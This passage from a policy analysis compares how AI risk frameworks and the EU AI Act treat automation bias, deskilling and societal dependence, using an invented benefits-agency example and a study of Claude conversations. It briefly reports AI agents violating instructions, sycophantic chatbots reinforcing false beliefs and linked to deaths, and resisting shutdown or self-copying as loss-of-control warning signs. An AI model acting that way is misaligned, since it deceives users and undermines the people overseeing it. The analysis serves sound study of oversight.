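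| Worst outcome | The marginalisation or extinction of humanity | Wider effects on society if many small losses pass a threshold |
| Reversibility | Regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible" | Unclear whether changes are temporary or lasting |

The International AI Safety Report uses stronger language about loss of control than about human autonomy, although it has less evidence for loss of control. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. Based on research published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause it. Some experts think it will never happen, while others think it is likely enough to deserve attention given how bad it would be. They disagree because they have different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend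 to behave and where people will deploy them.

The autonomy section has no such debate. It describes the research as "emerging", "mixed", "early-stage" and "nascent". Weak evidence is compatible with a small effect or a very large one, so these terms don't mean that the harm is mild, though readers could easily take them that way. The evidence is weaker here because researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in dealings with AI, little access to data on real use, and few long-term studies.

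The report also treats irreversibility unequally. Irreversibility is part of the definition of loss of control, so every qualifying case is hard to undo, whereas for autonomy it is an open research question. A society that could no longer take back work from its machines would fit the wording used for loss of control, since regaining control would be extremely costly. But because it would get there passively, it would fall under the autonomy section, which calls society-wide effects "highly speculative". A ranking of the two sections by the strength of their language would therefore partly reflect where the report draws the boundary between them.

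Both editions also describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt useless or harmful measures if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for proof. The dilemma is particularly sharp for slow harms such as deskilling, because the people who could have taught a skill may have retired by the time its loss is well documented across a profession.

### The UN panel's report

In July 2026 a second international body, a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly in 2025, reported on the same subject. Its 40 members serve in their personal capacity, and Bengio is one of its two co-chairs. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) sorts its findings into seven domains and places autonomy in the sixth, "Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety".

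The International AI Safety Report lists effects on autonomy and effects on jobs as the two consequences of spreading AI through society. The panel groups autonomy with personal development, culture and the protection of children, which partly answers the Oxford group's objection. It puts democracy and human rights in a separate domain, so a person's ability to run their own life and a people's ability to govern itself fall under different headings.

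Overall, the United Nations panel assesses the evidence much as Bengio and colleagues do. Evidence on flourishing and autonomy is "still emerging", and the path from individual use to effects on society, such as weaker civic participation, remains poorly understood. The panel is more specific about what is missing, noting that existing studies capture snapshots, such as measures of engagement and documented cases of harm, but not how the effects accumulate over time. The colonoscopy study and the labelling experiment both have this limitation.

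The International AI Safety Report also describes several forms of overreliance outside the autonomy domain. In its introduction, the report attributes excessive trust in chatbots to the fact that they produce fluent text more easily than factual text, and that users often take confident wording as a sign of accuracy. This can explain misplaced trust even in a chatbot without a human-like personality. About one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness, where a confident mistake can cause serious harm.

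The panel describes some harms in firmer language than the autonomy section does. It links sycophantic chatbots to several severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths. It also lists the "displacement of expertise" and psychological dependency among the things governments should avoid as they expand access to AI. On active loss of control, it reports growing evidence that AI agents, which pursue goals on their own, already violate instructions in some cases.

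The panel also describes national dependence, which does not result from individual users' habits. Most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and most UN members depend on systems that they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt". Even if a health ministry in such a country had careful staff who checked everything they could and had lost no skills, it could not oversee the system properly, because a company in another country holds the necessary knowledge. This resembles the opaque route to passive loss of control that Bengio described in 2025, and neither better training nor more alert staff would solve the problem.

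## The EU AI Act: automation bias as a weakness in human oversight

The International AI Safety Report describes overreliance and leaves the response to governments. One such response, the EU's AI Act, requires companies that build certain AI systems to help the people who supervise those systems stay aware of automation bias. The Act treats this bias as a problem because it could stop supervisors from protecting the health, safety and rights of the people a system affects. Article 14, the rule on supervision, does not address whether the supervisors themselves lose skills or independence.

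### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems. This legal category consists of AI in products that EU safety law already covers and AI for sensitive uses such as education, credit scoring, public services, asylum and criminal proceedings. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

The Act calls the company that develops an AI system the provider and an organisation that uses it a deployer. If a benefits office buys software to assess claims, the software company is the provider, the office is the deployer, and the officials who check the software's recommendations carry out the human oversight.

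The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording as of July 2026. The provider must supply the system in a way that lets the officials understand and monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The officials must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, which the clause calls automation bias.

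The provider has to enable officials to be aware of automation bias, but only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The bias is a tendency in the officials themselves, so a warning that the software makes mistakes probably isn't enough, since that falls under the separate requirement that they understand the system. The clause applies especially to systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, where an official formally decides but may in practice only agree with the system.

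The word "output" leaves a gap for omission errors. If an official overlooks an error in a claim because the software didn't flag it, it is unclear whether the absence of a flag counts as output, although the duty to enable monitoring may cover this case.

Providers can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The software company could design a screen that makes officials record their own view of a claim before they see the recommendation. Or it could leave the screen unchanged and tell the office, in the instructions, to have officials work in that order. Officials with a long queue would find the step much easier to skip in the second case.

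### What awareness leaves untouched

Article 14 does not forbid biased reliance, so an official who fully understands automation bias and still approves a wrong recommendation has not broken the rule. Skitka's students relied too much on the aid despite a warning, but the warning was about the aid and not their own habits, so the experiment doesn't quite test the Act's approach. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about instructions is a more direct reason to doubt that approach.

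Article 14 doesn't protect skills over time either. An official who has not assessed a claim unaided for six years may suspect a mistake without being able to find it. The Act gives that official the power to override the software but requires no practice at doing the work without it. Laux and Ruschemeier quote a warning in a European Parliament opinion from the drafting stage that people who only correct an AI system miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills. The recitals of the final Act, which explain its purpose, no longer discuss this.

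The clause also applies only to high-risk systems. The Act's list of sensitive uses does not include companionship, so the clause does not protect people who use AI companions. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use a chatbot for personal, non-professional purposes.

Article 6(3) also lets providers exempt systems in sensitive areas from the high-risk class by deciding for themselves that the systems pose no significant risk. A provider might decide this because its system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system meant only to support a decision can still sway it through automation bias. Article 14 would then not apply, although it was written for this situation.

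The second rule comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI in a product now serves a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for user assistance, convenience or better performance don't count. Both rules classify a system by its provider's intent, even though overreliance depends on how people use it. For example, workers may come to treat a convenience feature as a safety check because it usually catches problems.

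### Duties on the organisations that use AI

Article 14(4)(b), the clause on automation bias, is one of four provisions that bear on overreliance.

| Provision | Who must act | Systems covered | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(b) | Providers | High-risk | Enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias |
| Article 14(5) | Providers plan it, deployers carry it out | Remote biometric identification | Two people separately confirm each identification before anyone acts on it |
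| Article 26(2) | Deployers | High-risk | Assign oversight to competent, trained people with authority and support |
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers | All AI systems | Take measures to support staff's AI literacy |

Article 26 covers some conditions that awareness of automation bias can't change. Its requirement that overseers have authority matters because an official who isn't allowed to overrule the software can notice a mistake and still have to let it through. But the European Commission's *Article 26* page lists no limit on workload, and deployers can organise their own resources. An office that gives each trained official thirty seconds per claim might argue that it has complied. A regulator could answer that "necessary support" includes enough time.

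Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents. Slow skill loss would rarely trigger these duties, for the same reason that Li and colleagues expected few such cases in incident databases. For many of these systems, people have a right to be told when the system is involved in decisions about them, which helps people such as a rejected loan applicant who never chose to rely on the software.

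Article 14(5) comes closest to regulating behaviour. It covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, and bars the deployer from acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each checker would accept a wrong match 65% of the time, as Skitka's students did with wrong recommendations:

checkers fully independent: 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 42% of wrong matches get through

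second checker simply copies the first: 65% get through

The benefit depends on how independent the two checks are. Because teams are prone to automation bias too, the true figure would probably lie between these two. The rule also protects only against false matches, since nobody reviews a person the system failed to identify.

The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim, so the exception may remove the check where it is most needed. The exception is presumably meant to avoid delays, because a border post can't always find a second qualified officer.

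Article 4 applies most broadly but imposes the weakest requirement. The original text, shown on the European Commission's *Article 4* page, required organisations to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The Omnibus replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. Its stated reasons are the burden on smaller companies and the difficulty of finding one obligation to suit every organisation.

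The amended text adds that nobody has to guarantee any individual a specific level of literacy. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that the duty covers organisations of any size or sector, including those whose staff use general chatbots. Organisations don't need certificates or standard courses, but the regulator recommends keeping records because a lack of literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm. It suggests training that starts with the basics of data and AI, then covers the risks of the particular system, and then specific roles. The suggested topics don't include overreliance, although an organisation could cover it under risks.

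### Who controls the causes

Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act puts the awareness duty only on the provider, although the deployer controls several causes of automation bias and the bias appears in its officials' daily work. They attribute this allocation to the Act's origin in product safety law, which traditionally regulates manufacturers.

They propose to close part of the gap by reading the competence and training requirements in Article 26 to include awareness of automation bias, at least where the deployer controls its causes. Their reason is that lawmakers thought the bias important enough to name. This reading is reasonable, but Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, and a deployer could use that omission to contest a fine.

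Even providers could give design too little attention. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause as a duty to notify and put a paragraph about automation bias in the manual. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so someone has to check whether the measures work. They take examples of stronger measures from efforts to reduce racial and gender bias in American courts, including prompts in the work interface, a slower pace, simpler tasks, screens that don't frustrate their users, and records that could reveal a pattern of biased decisions.

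Measures against automation bias can also go too far and make people reject good advice. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. An official who accepts everything makes 50 mistakes. A suspicious official catches 40 of the wrong ones but also overturns 8% of the 950 right ones:

missed errors: 50 − 40 = 10

good recommendations overturned: 950 × 0.08 = 76

total: 86 mistakes

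The suspicious official shows much less automation bias, yet more claimants get a wrong decision. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus on this one bias may be a choice. To preserve human autonomy, lawmakers may prefer to tolerate human mistakes rather than let the power to decide shift to machines. If so, the Act does protect human agency for its own sake here, but the agency is the official's, and the extra mistakes harm the claimants.

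### The difficulty of proof

The provider's duty to make officials aware of automation bias is hard to enforce because awareness is a state of mind. A regulator could look for the bias itself as a sign that the provider had failed in this duty, but one bad decision proves little. An official may approve a wrong recommendation out of bias or after careful but mistaken thought. Showing a bias usually takes many decisions, and researchers normally do it by experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier think re-running an office's decisions as an experiment would probably cost too much for a court case.

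They expect expert testimony to be more practical. A psychologist could examine what the office told its officials about automation bias, or check time stamps for decisions made too quickly to involve real thought. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, so the time stamps should often be available. Six months of logs might reveal a short period of rushed decisions, but would reveal little about a decline in skill over several years.

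Experts would also need to know which decisions were wrong. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier borrow from other researchers, the provider of hiring software counts a result as unfair if a minority group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate of 30% is only 75% of the men's rate of 40%, so the result fails the test. The employer may still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such thresholds. Without agreement that the output was wrong, nobody can show that the overseer was wrong to accept it. The problem is worse in court proceedings, where a judgment can be tested only through another legal procedure.

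The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, offers a different test by restricting decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the lender's final decision rested decisively on the score, even if a person had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even when the provider and deployer have met all their duties under the AI Act and the overseer knows about automation bias.

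This test fits overreliance better because it depends on how much influence the machine had rather than what the overseer was aware of. But the restriction has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that the law authorises, and Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision.

### Testing overseers with planted errors

Providers and deployers can measure whether staff are aware of automation bias. AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system produces wrong outputs on purpose. The provider builds this function, and the deployer uses it to test whether staff notice the errors. The guide is not legally binding, and the agency plans to update it as standards develop.

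In one of its invented examples, software that proposes aid for poor families suggests an amount that doesn't match a family's income and needs. The official has to spot the problem, mark it as an error and enter the correct range. In the other, a system proposes the wrong insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to correct it.

The method gives the same overreliance rate that an experimenter would calculate. An official who accepts 6 of 20 planted errors has a rate of 30%. With 20 planted errors, the uncertainty is about 20 percentage points either way, so an office would need many more to compare officials fairly. It could estimate the rate for the whole team sooner.

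A deployer that repeated the test every year could also detect deskilling, because the official must supply the right answer as well as reject the wrong one. An official who still noticed wrong amounts but increasingly failed to correct them would be losing the skill of assessment. AESIA presents the mode as a test before release and a training exercise, and allows its use at any time in a suitable test environment. AESIA does not ask for yearly comparisons, but nothing in the method prevents them.

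The guide restricts planted errors to test environments because a fake error in live use could cause a real one. This is a sensible precaution, though it weakens the results. Officials who know they are being tested are likely to be more careful than usual, and a short session can't reproduce the gradual loss of suspicion that one expert described in the MIT survey.

AESIA also recommends recording both what the system proposed and what the person finally did. This would produce the many data points that Laux and Ruschemeier say are needed to prove bias. A record showing that officials accept 99% of proposals doesn't by itself show whether they are biased or the software is good, but it is much more informative when combined with planted errors.

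Another of the agency's recommendations may work against these. For high-risk uses, the agency generally prefers that a person validate each action, even when there are many. Unless an office hires more staff, reviewers will have less time for each case, which could increase automation bias. Reviewing a sample of cases thoroughly might catch more errors than glancing at all of them, but most of the people affected would then have decisions take effect before anyone checked their case.

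Harmonised standards, the technical specifications that help companies comply with the Act, are the main documents that could turn awareness of automation bias into design requirements. AESIA points to a draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, which was still in development in December 2025. Laux and Ruschemeier want such standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases such as the tendency to reject an algorithm's good advice, so that providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with the evidence. They consider testing every oversight arrangement the best method but doubt that legislators would impose the cost, so they suggest a checklist of causes and remedies, verified by psychologists, as an alternative.

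They relied on standards because they thought the Act was unlikely to be amended soon. The EU amended it a year later but did not change the clause on automation bias. The amendments do help in one way, by requiring the Commission's guidelines on applying the Act to cover Article 26 as well as Article 14. This gives the Commission a chance to spell out what deployers should do about automation bias.

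### Severity as tiers, fines and dates

The AI Act bans some practices, imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems, and leaves most others with few obligations. It has no severity scores and no separate tier for overreliance, so its treatment of overreliance depends on what the system is for. Hiring software is in the high-risk class and a tool for planning office parties is not, even if employees accept equally wrong outputs from both.

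This makes sense for single mistakes, because the harm of accepting a wrong output depends on what someone does with it. It works less well for dependence and deskilling, which can build up across many low-stakes uses. A person who hands all their writing and planning to AI may never use a high-risk system. Laux and Ruschemeier note a related omission in the Act, which does not class a system as high-risk for having a design especially likely to cause automation bias.

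Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider who fails to enable awareness of automation bias could face a substantial fine. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website, fines can reach 3% of global annual turnover for breaches of high-risk duties and 7% for banned practices. These ceilings give a rough idea of how lawmakers ranked different breaches, but they don't show whether neglecting automation bias is worse than neglecting a system's accuracy, because the 3% ceiling applies to both.

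These are maximum amounts, and the penalty would depend on the case. The Act also allows warnings and other non-monetary measures. For small mid-cap companies, which are slightly too big to be small or medium-sized, the EU has now set the limit at the percentage or a fixed sum, whichever is lower.

These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons include delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities. Of the four provisions in the table above, only the literacy duty already applies. No court or regulator has yet had to decide what it takes to "remain aware".

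A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Selling one unit before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same model. A company that sold a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same design to private employers without meeting Article 14. Software rarely stays unchanged for long, so the exemption may often be short, depending on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

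The delay matters more for some harms than for others. Awareness of automation bias would be as useful in 2028 as in 2026, but officials who start using a system now will have used it for years before anyone has to warn them about relying on it. By then, they may have formed habits of reliance and lost skills.

### Does the Act cover a whole society's dependence?

The Act protects agency most strongly in Article 5, which bans, among other practices, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. This covers a chatbot designed to trick people into harmful decisions they wouldn't otherwise make, but not widespread dependence on an honest and helpful one.

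From 2 December 2026 the article will also ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Union says the non-consensual images damage "personal autonomy", among other things. DeepMind's 2023 taxonomy also classes such deepfakes as an autonomy harm. In both, autonomy means a person's control over their own body and image, which has little to do with reliance.

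The high-risk rules can't easily capture a collective harm because they apply to one system at a time. Suppose 5,000 benefits offices each use software that meets every requirement, with trained officials who know about automation bias. If each office also stops teaching recruits to assess claims by hand, the country will eventually have nobody who can do it, even though no provider or deployer would have caused this alone.

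The Act's category of systemic risk looks more suitable, since it includes harm to society as a whole, and dependence on a few chatbots could become widespread enough to qualify. But the risk must also be specific to the most advanced models, and the definition leaves room to argue over whether dependence is. A critic could say it isn't, because people have relied too much on far simpler machines. A regulator could reply that people hand over whole areas of judgement only when a model is good enough to take them on, so dependence on that scale is a consequence of advanced capability.

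The 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does include loss of control among systemic risks, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* noted, but it is a weaker instrument than the Act. The European Union says such codes have "limited legal effect" and that following one doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, although providers may rely on a code that has been assessed as adequate. The Code is also addressed to companies that develop models, which can test whether a model resists shutdown but can't make a ministry's staff read the model's logs. Even a broad definition of loss of control would therefore leave passive loss of control largely for others to address.

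The AI literacy rules come closest to a measure for society as a whole. The Omnibus requires the Commission and member states to support organisations' literacy efforts, and suggests that they draw on European frameworks for citizens' digital skills and for AI literacy in primary and secondary schools. This partly answers the Oxford group's concern about children, who are missing from the rest of the Act's provisions on overreliance. But the Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge to deploy AI in an informed way and to understand its risks, so a school could teach it well without its pupils ever learning to write an essay without AI.

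## One example classified under every framework

In this invented example, a benefits agency gives its caseworkers software that reads each claim and recommends whether to pay it. The software mistakes a one-off payment for a regular wage and recommends refusing a claim from Ana, a cleaner entitled to $700 a month. Her caseworker accepts the recommendation, and Ana has to appeal for five months before she gets her money.

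Seven years later, the agency's experienced assessors have retired, and their successors have only ever reviewed the software's recommendations. The software now makes few mistakes, but the office has lost the skill of assessing claims without it.

Later still, the example becomes one of national dependence. Every benefits office in the country uses software like this, all of it from two suppliers. The appeal tribunals use it too, so nobody can contest its decisions effectively, and the ministry can't replace it without stopping payments to ten million people.

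The software's design affects which frameworks apply. Weidinger and colleagues cover generative systems, which they define as producing new output rather than analysing existing data, and Bengio and colleagues cover only general-purpose AI. A statistical model that scored claims would fall outside both, although caseworkers could rely on it just as heavily. The MIT repository and the EU's AI Act would cover the software under either design. This example assumes that the software runs on a general-purpose language model and writes out its recommendations, so that all the frameworks apply.

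### The wrong refusal

The AI Act fits Ana's case best. Public benefits are among the Act's high-risk uses, so the provider must help caseworkers stay aware of automation bias. According to the European Commission's page, the Act's article on human oversight also covers risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A regulator could argue that this includes approving recommendations without reading the claim.

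But the caseworker's mistake does not break any rule in Article 14, which requires a second person's check only for remote biometric identification. One person can refuse Ana her rent money, although a football club would need two people to confirm a face match before ejecting a banned fan.

In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, the refusal fits subdomain 5.1 (overreliance and unsafe use), though that definition is about users and Ana never used the software. Of the other subdomains on the repository's public page, 7.3 (lack of capability or robustness) fits the software's error, and 3.1 (false or misleading information) fits the caseworker's false belief about Ana's income. Coders have to pick one subdomain and record whether a human or an AI system caused the harm. Since both did, they would record the cause as "other".

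Bengio and colleagues would split the event between two classes. The misleading advice is a reliability problem, which they class as a malfunction. The caseworker's acceptance of it is automation bias, which they discuss under human autonomy, a systemic risk.

DeepMind's 2023 taxonomy covers this example only if its categories are stretched. It defines overreliance as dependence, but a caseworker can accept one wrong recommendation without depending on the software. The entry on false beliefs, listed under misinformation, is a closer fit, but here the caseworker holds the false belief and someone else is harmed by it.

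### The lost skill

DeepMind's definition works much better for the office that can't assess claims. The new caseworkers are materially dependent on the software because they can't do their jobs without it. The taxonomy's example of skill atrophy doesn't describe them, though, because they never had the skill.

The case fits two of the repository's categories, 5.1 because it involves material dependence and 5.2 (loss of human agency and autonomy) because it involves handing over key decisions. In Bengio and colleagues' framework, it clearly belongs under human autonomy, next to the colonoscopy study.

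The AI Act has no rule on maintaining staff skills, but one clause might be read to cover them. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to bring a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state". A lawyer for claimants could argue that no halt is safe if the office can't pay anyone afterwards. The agency would probably answer that the phrase describes the software, not the office, which seems the more natural reading.

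The software now makes few mistakes, so there is also a serious argument that the office has lost nothing important. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbot conversations, argues that losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. By this test, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered. Caseworkers probably are, because without the skill they can't tell whether a refusal is right. The office learns of a wrong refusal only if the claimant appeals and somebody competent looks at the case, whereas a traveller soon finds out if the satellite signal is wrong.

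### National dependence

The MIT repository covers only parts of national dependence. Delegated decisions fall under 5.2, and the power of the two suppliers falls under 6.1, power centralization. Rules that haven't kept pace with the software fall under 6.5, governance failure. People's inability to contest a decision fits 7.4, lack of transparency, which includes difficulty holding anyone accountable and finding and correcting errors.

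Experts run into the same difficulty. One expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues imagined people delegating decisions to tools owned by two AI companies, weakening their critical thinking and giving the companies more influence. Saeri and colleagues printed this comment under both loss of agency and power centralization.

The case looks more serious when classified under power centralization than under overreliance. The power centralization category had the fourth-highest mean severity and an 18% chance of catastrophe by 2030, while the overreliance category ranked 20th.

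DeepMind's taxonomy has no entry for this case, although the evaluation framework in the same paper gives a good reason to look for one. Weidinger and colleagues draw on safety engineering, where specialists learned that checking each component separately doesn't establish that a complex system is safe. Similarly, each benefits office could pass its own test while the country as a whole lost any way to manage without the software.

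International bodies disagree about whether the welfare example is a loss of control. Bengio and colleagues mention passive loss of control only in a footnote. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists gradual, systemic change, in which AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, as one route to loss of control. That describes the welfare system well. But the warning signs it suggests tracking include systems copying themselves or resisting shutdown, and benefits software that follows instructions would do neither.

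The AI Act regulates each system separately and has no rule for them together. The ministry might also dispute that there is any harm. If caseworkers used to refuse 4% of valid claims and the software refuses 3%, 100,000 fewer people out of ten million lose money they are owed. Despite this gain, the country has lost the ability to notice if the rate rises, or to change the system if voters want different rules.

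### Placing the later stages on the survey's scale

Ana's loss of $3,500 is negligible, which scores 1 out of 5 on the MIT survey's severity scale.

Now suppose that the office with the lost skill serves 5,000 people like Ana and the software fails for a month. The office pays $3.5 million late, which is "substantial" if late payment counts as a loss. Staff who could still assess claims might catch up in three days, which would delay about $350,000, a "minor" harm. If an expert thinks there is a 10% chance of such a failure and expects negligible harm otherwise, the two offices score:

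skill lost: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2

skill kept: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1

Losing its professional skill raises the office's score by only 0.1. But the survey asked about worldwide harm, so an expert would have to add up the harm across many offices.

National dependence scores higher, though not because the country is trapped. Ten million people receiving $700 a month get $84 billion a year. If the software wrongly refuses 3% of that, and nobody can correct it:

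$84 billion × 0.03 × 5 years = $12.6 billion

This falls into a gap in the scale, because severe financial loss ends at $10 billion and catastrophic loss starts at $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap, which they created when they raised the catastrophic threshold after pilot tests. One expert asked which level to choose for losses in between.

The highest level in any column counts, and the column on human and civil rights rates this case as severe. Its threshold is systematic violations affecting hundreds of thousands of people, and 3% of ten million is 300,000. If working appeals corrected two-thirds of the errors, the financial loss would be $4.2 billion, which is also severe. The power to contest decisions would therefore save claimants $8.4 billion without changing the level.

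Harm confined to one country would be unlikely to reach the scale's top level. Most of the scale's non-financial descriptions of catastrophe, such as infrastructure collapse, require continental or global damage. Benefits would have to stop completely for more than 14 months to cause a $100 billion loss. "Authoritarian lock-in" is the closest entry to a system that nobody can replace, but it refers to a regime, and this country may still hold free elections.

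The survey also has a 2030 time limit. An agency that bought the software in 2025 would lose the skill in 2032, so an expert who followed the instructions strictly would leave out both later stages.

### The frameworks side by side

| | DeepMind taxonomy (2023) | MIT repository | MIT expert survey | International AI Safety Report 2026 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusal | Misinformation, by stretching | 5.1, 7.3 or 3.1 | Repository's categories; negligible | Malfunction and systemic risk | Article 14, on automation bias |
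| Lost skill | Overreliance | 5.1 or 5.2 | Repository's categories; close to negligible | Human autonomy | "Safe state" clause, by stretching |
| National dependence | No entry | Parts of 5.2, 6.1, 6.5 and 7.4 | Repository's categories; severe | A footnote and a speculative passage | No rule |
| Who is harmed | Mainly the user | Users (5.1), people in general (5.2) | Users and the public most of all | Users and people subject to AI decisions | People the system affects |
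| Time | Some effects appear slowly | After deployment | 2025 to 2030 | Mostly short studies | While the system is in use |
| Reversibility | No assessment | No assessment | Largely missing from the scale | Unknown for autonomy | Overseers can override or stop the system |
| Severity | No score | No score | 5.1 ranks 20th of 24; 5.2 is outside the top five | Described in words | High-risk class, no score |
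| Who must act | Developers, public authorities and other public bodies | Nobody named | General-purpose developers and governments above all | No recommendations | Providers, then deployers |

Most of the frameworks start from the person using the system, and even the AI Act, which puts the duty on the provider, locates the bias in the people overseeing the system. This describes Ana's caseworker fairly well, although the caseworker's managers chose how many claims she handles in a day. It explains much less about the later stages, when managers stopped teaching recruits to assess claims and ministers put the same software into the tribunals.

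Saeri and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of actor. The caseworker is an AI user, the agency a deployer, the ministry a governance actor and Ana an "affected stakeholder". For nearly all the risks, the panel rated affected stakeholders as highly or extremely vulnerable, but gave them minimal or moderate responsibility for addressing those risks. One expert argued that affected stakeholders lack the power to reduce the risk, so holding them responsible would add to the harm.

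Another expert, writing about fraud, objected to blaming governance actors, arguing that they are like judges, who hold criminals responsible but aren't responsible for the crimes. The comparison doesn't fit public benefits because the state also runs the agency, so it would be regulating its own software.

The frameworks also tend to list the society-wide harm under a different heading from individual reliance, or to omit it. A ministry that looked up overreliance in them would find advice about the caseworker but might miss the risks of having two suppliers and no independent tribunal.

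### Do small losses add up?

The strongest case for treating reliance as a collective danger is Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 argument about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society as AI takes over their roles. Sharma and colleagues add that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI systems.

In the welfare example, offices that use the software decide more claims a day, so the ministry closes the offices that don't use it. If the software's recommendations are slightly stricter than caseworkers' own decisions would have been, the country ends up with a stricter welfare policy that nobody voted for.

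Sharma and colleagues also note that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much of the individual disempowerment they study. So national dependence isn't always a late stage of overreliance. If a ministry dismissed all its caseworkers and let the software decide, citizens would lose influence over their welfare system, though no caseworkers would be left to rely on the software too much.

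One reason to keep the category individual is that researchers have measured people accepting wrong outputs and losing skills, but nobody has measured a society passing a threshold of dependence. Evaluators can also test for individual overreliance, for example by counting how many planted errors a caseworker catches. A category for societal dependence might fill up with speculation that no one could check.

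The other argument is that people can relearn or replace skills. How quickly depends on how many assessors remain to teach the others:

years to rebuild = log(assessors needed ÷ assessors left) ÷ log(1 + people each can train a year)

Suppose the country needs 20,000 assessors and each can train five people a year, who then become trainers. With 1,000 assessors left, rebuilding takes about 1.7 years. With ten, it takes about 4.2 years, so losing 99% of the remaining experts adds only about two and a half years. These figures are optimistic because they assume that assessors do nothing but teach, and the software would have to keep paying people in the meantime.

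The formula gives no answer when no assessors are left. But benefits rules are written down, so lawyers or officials from another country could probably start again from the text. Surgery would be much harder to recover that way. The argument that lost skills can be relearned is therefore good for some skills, as long as somebody keeps them and the country can wait. It is weaker when the same software has replaced the people who would have taught others.

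### Disempowerment in real chatbot conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Their study provides the largest direct evidence so far, though it is about individuals. The lead author works at Anthropic, so this is partly a company's study of its own product. Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper.

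The researchers count people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Someone's real values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each problem. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

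Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality was the most common of the three problems, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. It usually came from the chatbot agreeing too eagerly with what the user already believed, and less often from inventing facts. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the problems, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

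The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message the chatbot had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (roughly 270). They consider these figures a likely lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it.

The ratings are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels, and one level is the difference between "mild" and "moderate". The filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

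Conversations in which users seemed more dependent on the chatbot also had more potential for disempowerment. Some of the most dependent users asked it whether to shower or eat first. The correlation supports the idea that reliance and loss of agency, which the repository puts in separate subdomains, occur together. But the same model rated both from the same transcript, so one rating may have influenced the other.

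Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those where users had apparently come to believe something false. Approval was well below average only where users showed signs of having acted against their values or judged by values that weren't theirs. This gives less reason to hope that people will notice and correct the problem. If caseworkers are similar, an agency that asks them whether they like the software will learn little about whether it misleads them.

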